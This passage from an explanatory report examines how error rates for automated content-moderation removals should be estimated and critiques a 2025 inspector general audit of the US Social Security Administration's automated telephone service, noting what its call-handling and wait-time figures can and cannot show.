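Only the 6% figure estimates the released-error rate for removals. The 2% figure is too low because, as with benefit appeals, it leaves out mistakes that nobody contested. If a platform reported 98% accuracy on this basis, it would be measuring how rarely users won a complaint.

The language breakdown can reveal high error rates in less widely used languages that the average hides. If 950,000 of the removals were in widely used languages and 5% of those were wrong, while 25% of the other 50,000 were wrong, the overall rate would still be 6%. The audit would need to sample each small language separately.

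Even a sound error rate for removals doesn't cover the posts that the software left up. If the software scans a billion posts and leaves up one harmful post for every 1,000 it scans, it misses a million harmful posts, and none of them appear in the table. Removing only the most blatant posts would make the removal error rate very low but leave more harm online. Finding the missed posts requires checking a random sample of those left up, as with dismissed fraud alerts.

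The reports can support a claim about wrongful removals if the platform explains how it drew and judged its sample, but they can't support a claim that the platform finds most of the harmful content.

### Social Security's automated telephone service

In December 2025 the US Social Security Administration announced in *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025) that an audit had confirmed the accuracy of its telephone figures. The announcement quotes the auditors correctly, but they checked whether the agency had calculated its figures properly, not whether callers got the right answers.

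The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025) covers the agency's national number for the year to September 2025:

| What happened to the call | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Automation handled it | 35 million | 37% |
| An employee handled it | 33 million | 35% |
| The call was abandoned | 23 million | 25% |
| The caller got a busy message | 3 million | 3% |

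Automation handled 37% of all calls and 51% of the calls the agency counts as served. Both figures are correct, but someone who wanted to make automation look more successful could cite only the second.

The automated service includes a chatbot that answers 74 common questions, and it can complete some requests, such as replacing a Medicare card. From May 2025, the agency counted a call as abandoned there if the caller hung up without giving a response or completing a task. A caller who heard an answer, found it useless and hung up may therefore count as served, so "handled" has much the same weakness here as "resolved" does in customer service. If that caller rang again and reached an employee, they would presumably count twice.

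The auditors recalculated the monthly figures from the telephone system's data, tested the agency's formulas and compared its published totals with its internal ones. They didn't audit the telephone system, and none of these checks involved judging whether an answer was right.

The agency surveys callers, and 87% of respondents said their problem was resolved on first contact. But callers who deal only with the automated service don't get the survey, so the 87% can't support any claim about automation. The agency also reviews transcripts of automated and human calls, which could yield an error rate, but the audit doesn't report one. People can comment on the automated service on the agency's website, but those who do aren't a random sample.

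The agency also discovered that it had been overcounting automated calls. It had counted each response as a call, so a caller who asked about a replacement card and then an office address counted twice. It changed the method in April 2025, and the auditors say the figures were accurate from May. If the annual total of 35 million still includes uncorrected figures for earlier months, it is too high. The number of callers served fell from 6.6 million in April to 5.1 million in May. Correcting an overcount could explain the drop, but a surge of calls earlier in the year had also been easing.

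The agency served 68 million callers, 65% more than the year before, or an increase of about 27 million. Automated calls rose from about 300,000 a month to almost 2.9 million a month, or by about 31 million over the year. They therefore account for the whole increase, and employees seem to have served somewhat fewer people than before. The earlier year's figures come from a different telephone system, and the auditors didn't check them. Still, the reported improvement depends mostly on automated calls, and the audit includes no measure of their quality.

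Shorter waits are better evidence of improvement, although the headline figure understates them. The agency reported an average wait of 7 minutes in September 2025, down from 30 in January, but that average counts people who accept the first offer of a callback as waiting zero minutes. In September, those people waited about 62 minutes for the call, and people who stayed on the line for an employee waited about 19. Both waits were still much shorter than in January.

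The average wait on the national number fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5. Automation may have helped by keeping simple questions out of the queue, but in July the agency also began assigning about 1,000 people a day from local offices to the number. The auditors didn't examine whether service at the local offices suffered.

The published evidence therefore supports the claim that automation handles a large number of calls, and that people who wanted an employee waited less than before. It does not show how often the automated answers were wrong or failed to help. Experts could judge a random sample of automated calls using the transcripts and, where necessary, the callers' records. If they found no errors in 299 calls, the agency could rule out an error rate of 1%, or about 29,000 calls a month. The agency could also offer the survey to callers who never spoke to an employee, and count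 how many of them called again within a week.
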